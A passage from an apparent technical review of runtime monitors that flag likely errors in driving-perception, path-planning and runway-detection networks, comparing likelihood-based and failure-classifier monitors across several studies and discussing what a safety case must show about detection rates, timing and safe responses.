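| Errors caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% | 60% | 2.5% |

Monitors A and B have the same AUROC, and B has the lower false-alarm rate at 95% detection. But dangerous frames are rare, so a system that asks the driver to take over can tolerate very few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, only A is useful.

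Neither measure reflects how dangerous an error is or whether the alarm comes in time. Missing a pedestrian counts the same as missing a parked car. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that infer safety from a monitor's accuracy or recall (the share of target cases it catches). They point out that a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious hazards.

### Predicting errors in lane maps and planned paths

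In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) directly tested whether unfamiliarity predicts errors in two existing networks. LaneSegNet maps the surrounding lanes from seven camera views, and VAD uses camera images to plan a path for the next three seconds.

For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than 0.5 m from the true ones. For VAD, a frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the driver's path avoided. VAD failed in 31% of 5,119 test frames.

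One group of monitors fitted a Gaussian mixture to the networks' internal features and treated a low likelihood as a warning. Of all the monitors, these are the most similar to how the TNO system computes doubt. The others were small classifiers trained on examples of failures. Some of them used the internal features, and others used only information available from outside the network. For LaneSegNet, this was the predicted lanes. For VAD, it was the planned path, the vehicle's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". The table gives the AUROC for predicting failures.

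| Monitor | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of camera-image features | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of features in a view from above | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure classifier on internal features | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Failure classifier on outside information | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Failure classifier on both | 0.81 | 0.89 |

For VAD, the likelihood of the image features predicted failure no better than chance. For LaneSegNet, it was somewhat useful. The better of LaneSegNet's likelihood monitors flagged 16% of frames, and the predicted lanes were off by an average of 0.66 m in those frames, compared with 0.47 m in the rest.

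Each network's training and test frames came from the same collection of recordings, so probably few test frames were very unfamiliar. The VAD result mainly shows that small differences in likelihood between ordinary frames barely predict planning errors. Low likelihood might still be a useful warning in very unfamiliar conditions, such as a network's first snowstorm.

If the system rejects the highest-scoring fifth of VAD's frames, the failure rate in the remaining frames drops from 31% to 20% when the classifier uses internal features and to 17% when it uses outside information. Adding the internal features to the outside information did not clearly improve the results for either network.

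Turning explains some of the high scores for VAD. Advani and colleagues also counted a frame as an error if the planned path's final direction differed from the driver's by more than 10 degrees. The driving command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, because they are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. A monitor can therefore get a high AUROC by detecting turns, even if it cannot detect which turns are planned badly.

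Measuring failure by the distance from the driver's path also favours a monitor that sees the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore tested two failures that depend on information the outside monitor did not have. The first was touching the edge of the road where the driver's path did not. The outside monitor still predicted this better, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.78 for internal features. The second was passing within a metre of another road user, which is closer to an accident than most of the other failures. It was also among the hardest to predict, with both monitors reaching an AUROC of only about 0.70.

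All the VAD tests used recorded drives, in which the planned path has no effect on what happens next. The LaneSegNet measure leaves out lanes that the network missed entirely, and missing a lane may be the more dangerous mistake.

### Three monitors for runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The task differs from driving, but the study distinguishes unfamiliar data from errors and reports the drawbacks of each monitor.

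The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended operating conditions. The second compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixels are) with their distributions in the training images, and rejects the image if any value is extreme. This is a simple form of likelihood-based doubt, with one density per feature. The third rejects an image if the network's internal features fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

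Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share the network gets right but the monitor rejects. Unlike the AUROC, these measures depend on how common errors are. The table shows the results for 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The last column can be calculated from the others.

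| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The network is wrong on 20.2% of all images, so it would be wrong on about 20% of the images that a monitor rejected at random. It is wrong on 21% of the images that the appearance monitor rejects, which is hardly better. Together, the three monitors catch 48% of the errors, but they reject 41% of the images, and random rejection at that rate would catch 41% of the errors. The network is still wrong on 18% of the images that all three accept.

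A second experiment added artificial brightness, blur, fog and noise to the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The appearance monitor rejected all of these images, while the internal-feature monitor caught only 6% of the errors. However, these changes affect the properties that the appearance monitor measures, so the test favored it.

In medium fog, the appearance monitor rejected 79% of the images, although the network was wrong on only 26%. Errors were no more common among the rejected images than among foggy images in general, so the monitor detected the fog but did not identify which images the network would get wrong.

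The appearance monitor can reduce risk even under fog or noise, because it rejects more images in conditions where the network fails more often. But Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images to be used in a safety-critical system.

### Checking both the scene and the plan

Wang and colleagues describe REDOUBT, a 2025 system that separately checks how familiar a traffic scene is and how uncertain the planned path is. It treats the situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the plan is certain.

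REDOUBT measures how familiar a scene is by using flow matching to estimate the likelihood of the planner's internal features. Flow matching trains a network to move points step by step from a simple distribution, here a Gaussian mixture, to the distribution of the training features. To find the likelihood of a new scene's features, the system moves them back to the Gaussian mixture, much as a normalizing flow does. The familiarity score combines this likelihood with a score for the planner's confidence in its candidate paths. Leaving out the confidence score made the familiarity score slightly less accurate.

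A second network predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision that is the vehicle's fault or leave the drivable area. Its training labels are calculated from distances on the map rather than taken from recorded accidents. The method covers the vehicle with circles and adds a penalty whenever an obstacle is less than one radius from a circle's centre. For a radius of 1 m and an obstacle 0.5 m from the centre, the collision penalty is e^(1 − 0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.65. A path is labelled dangerous if its average penalty is above a threshold.

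Wang and colleagues tested REDOUBT with four planners on nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving scenes that can also be run as simulations. They sorted the scenes into 73 types and trained the planners only on the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data. The rarer types served as unfamiliar scenes. The results below are averages over the four planners in simulations where other road users reacted to the vehicle.

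| Task | AUROC | Mistakes at the 95% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising unfamiliar scenes | 0.82 | 61% of unfamiliar scenes pass as familiar |
| Predicting collisions | 0.76 | 58% of collision-free drives trigger an alarm |
| Predicting departures from the drivable area | 0.79 | 53% of drives that stay on it trigger an alarm |

The 95% is the share of familiar scenes that pass in the first row and the share of failures caught in the other two, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The familiarity score does better than the best existing method, which had an AUROC of 0.76, but it misses most unfamiliar scenes when set to pass 95% of familiar ones. The results for collisions and departures come from the second check and do not show whether an unfamiliar scene makes a failure more likely.

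With both checks in use, REDOUBT detected 91% of "potential unsafe scenarios", a category that includes every unfamiliar scene, even those in which the planner drove without a violation. Of that 91%, unfamiliar scenes with a violation account for 78.6 percentage points, unfamiliar scenes without one for 10.7, and familiar scenes with one for 1.2. Wang and colleagues do not report how many familiar scenes had violations, so REDOUBT may have caught most of them or only a few. They also do not give a false-alarm rate for the combined system, which matters because a monitor that flagged every scene would detect 100% of the potential unsafe scenarios.

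### How the test data shape the results

In all three studies, checking the input alone was not enough. Advani and colleagues got their best results from the planned path and the vehicle's motion. Dario and colleagues found that the internal-feature monitor was the most selective on ordinary images. In REDOUBT, the second check is needed to catch violations in familiar scenes.

The studies differ on how well the alternatives work when conditions change. The internal-feature monitor for runways failed almost completely under heavy noise, perhaps because the noise disturbed the features the monitor relied on. Advani and colleagues did not test their classifiers under comparable changes. A classifier trained on past failures may not recognise new ones, so testing it on scenes from the same collection favours it.

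REDOUBT's test gives rare scenes far more weight than they would have on the road. They make up 5% of the data, but Wang and colleagues used up to 500 scenes of each type, rare or common. This makes performance on rare scenes easier to measure, but an overall detection rate for this mix does not apply to normal driving.

A more informative test would keep the natural mix of scenes, hold back whole regions or seasons from training, and count dangerous errors rather than unfamiliar scenes. It would need far more driving data because dangerous errors are rare.

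### What a safety case has to show

A manufacturer that relies on a monitor has to justify that reliance in its safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. Engineers first set out the component's role and the hazards it can contribute to, then translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component. The next three stages cover the data, the training and the independent verification of the trained model. In the last stage, engineers check whether the component still meets its requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

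A safety case is a tree of claims. Each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence, and holds only under stated assumptions and in a stated context. A density estimator learns from data, as the perception component does, so a safety case that relies on one must also cover the estimator's data and verification.

The training data must match the intended operating conditions. Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 training images with their definition of those conditions and found that only 64% fell within it, so they removed the rest before training. A density fitted to the full set would have scored landings outside the intended conditions as familiar.

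For cars, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, because the intended function is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. A scenario is unknown if engineers have not identified it, whereas doubt concerns what is missing from the training data. A dangerous kind of left turn can therefore be unknown even if it occurs many times in the recordings, because no one has noticed the danger. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles and covers both safety arguments and measures during operation.

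Suppose a manufacturer claims that a monitor reduces the dangerous errors of a cut-in predictor from one per 1,000 km to one per 10,000 km. The manufacturer has to show that the monitor catches 90% of these errors early enough, including the errors that share a cause with the monitor's own mistakes, and that the vehicle's response doesn't create a comparable danger.

### The share of dangerous errors

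Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a general demand for a "robust" detector. Such numbers are easier to derive for some components than for others. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a person. Its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A laser distance is not enough for a car that must distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles, and stopping for every object would make the car nearly useless.

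Engineers need many errors to show that a monitor has a high detection rate. To claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of dangerous errors, they need to test it on at least 29 independent dangerous errors, and it has to catch all of them. To claim 99%, they need 299. If the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 km, collecting 299 takes about 299,000 km of driving, and a network that makes errors less often requires more.

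Engineers can produce errors much faster by adding fog or noise to images. But then they choose how often each problem occurs, and the detection rate applies only to that mixture. The test may leave out errors on familiar data, which are the ones a likelihood-based monitor misses. In the example with 10,000 frames, even perfect recognition of unfamiliar data catches only 34% of errors, so better density estimation could not support a claim that the monitor catches 90%.

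### Time to respond

Hodge and colleagues note that very few papers report computing times, and even fewer report the longest time a computation can take. An average is not enough because the vehicle may have to react when the computation is slow. REDOUBT adds 3 to 11 milliseconds to planners that produce a new plan every 50 milliseconds, so computing time need not be the main obstacle.

When the doubt rises matters more than how many of the network's failures a monitor flags. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is 80 m from a stationary vehicle that its network fails to recognise. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 64 m, so the alarm has to come within the first 16 m, or about 0.6 seconds. At ten frames per second, the car would record about 29 frames before hitting the vehicle if it did not brake. A monitor that flagged only the last 23 would have a detection rate of about 80%, but even its first alarm would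 come too late to avoid the collision.

The evidence should therefore include the time between the first alarm and the last moment when the response can still work. None of the three studies reports this. REDOUBT's simulations could in principle provide it, because the planner's decisions change what happens next.

### Independence from the network

To know how far a monitor reduces risk, engineers need the probability that it misses an error the network has made. This can be much higher than the monitor's average miss rate on unfamiliar data. In the example, a monitor that recognises 90% of unfamiliar frames, equally often whether the network's answer is right or wrong, catches 135 of the 435 errors. It misses the other 69%, so the error rate falls from 4.35% to only 3%.

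Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors that form part of the network from separate models placed around it. A built-in detector saves computing time, but its performance depends closely on the network's. A separate model can still depend on the same camera or recordings as the network. For example, if a tracking fault was common in the training recordings, a density model fitted to them will score the fault as normal, and the network will have learned from the same faulty data.

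The three runway monitors caught errors almost independently. Separately they caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. Independent monitors with these rates would together catch 51%, and these caught 48%. Dario and colleagues take the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But monitors that rejected images at random would also be independent, so the combined result has to be weighed against the loss of availability.

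### A response that is itself safe

The effect of a response depends on where the vehicle is. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that reads a sign correctly but wrongly applies it outside the exit it is meant for. Stopping abruptly on the main carriageway could cause an accident. A safety case also has to examine what the response to a false alarm could cause in the vehicle's location, because the monitor triggers that response while the network is working correctly.

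In the runway results, all three monitors together produced 3.2 needless rejections for every justified one. The monitors therefore reduce overall harm only if a needless rejection does less than about a third of the harm that a justified one prevents. Slowing down slightly in response to a rejection is more likely to meet this condition than stopping in a live lane.

Evidence for this step has to come from tests of the whole vehicle. But Hodge and colleagues observe that most research on unfamiliar data examines how it affects the learned component rather than the system around it.

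### The case for an imperfect monitor

Defenders of likelihood-based doubt can reply that a monitor does not have to catch every kind of error. Engineers can measure the network's error rate on familiar data before release, and the monitor can then warn when the vehicle leaves the conditions where that measurement holds. This is a narrower claim than error detection, and it fits what a density measures.

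Let u be the share of unfamiliar frames, e the error rate on familiar frames, and m the share of unfamiliar frames that the monitor misses. Even if the network is wrong on every unfamiliar frame the monitor misses, the rate of undetected errors is at most

(1 − u) × e + u × m.

With u at 5%, e at 3% and m at 10%, the limit is 2.85% + 0.5% = 3.35%. Without a monitor, m is 100% and the limit is 7.85%. Engineers can make this argument without knowing how often the network fails on unfamiliar data, which is very hard to find out in advance.

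They still have to know m, which depends on the kind of unfamiliar data. In the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, the strongest monitor overall missed far more rain images than snow images. An average over tested conditions is weak evidence about a condition that nobody thought to test.

A density also has the advantage of needing no examples of failures. A classifier can only learn from errors that someone has recorded and labelled, and there may be no such examples of a new kind of failure. Engineers can also use high doubt to identify recordings they should add to the training data, even if the doubt comes too late for the vehicle to react.

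The reply works only if doubt adds information that the existing checks lack. Advani and colleagues propose testing this by taking the best monitor without the new information, adding the information, and comparing the two versions on the same frames. A likelihood score should have to pass this test in both ordinary and changed conditions.

In the runway study, adding the appearance monitor to the internal-feature monitor raised the safety gain on ordinary images from 4.0% to 7.1% of all images and the availability cost from 6.6% to 20.2%. Errors made up about 19% of the additional rejections. The network was wrong on 18% of the images that the internal-feature monitor had accepted, so rejecting the same number of those images at random would have caught about as many errors. Under heavy noise, adding the appearance monitor raised the share of errors caught from 6% to 100%, but the two monitors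 together rejected every image.

Engineers could therefore set the doubt threshold high enough that the monitor responds only to severe departures from the training data, such as heavy noise. The monitor would then rarely interrupt ordinary driving, and checks on the planned path could catch more of the familiar errors. The vehicle would still need another safeguard against mild fog and other changes that can mislead the network without crossing the threshold.
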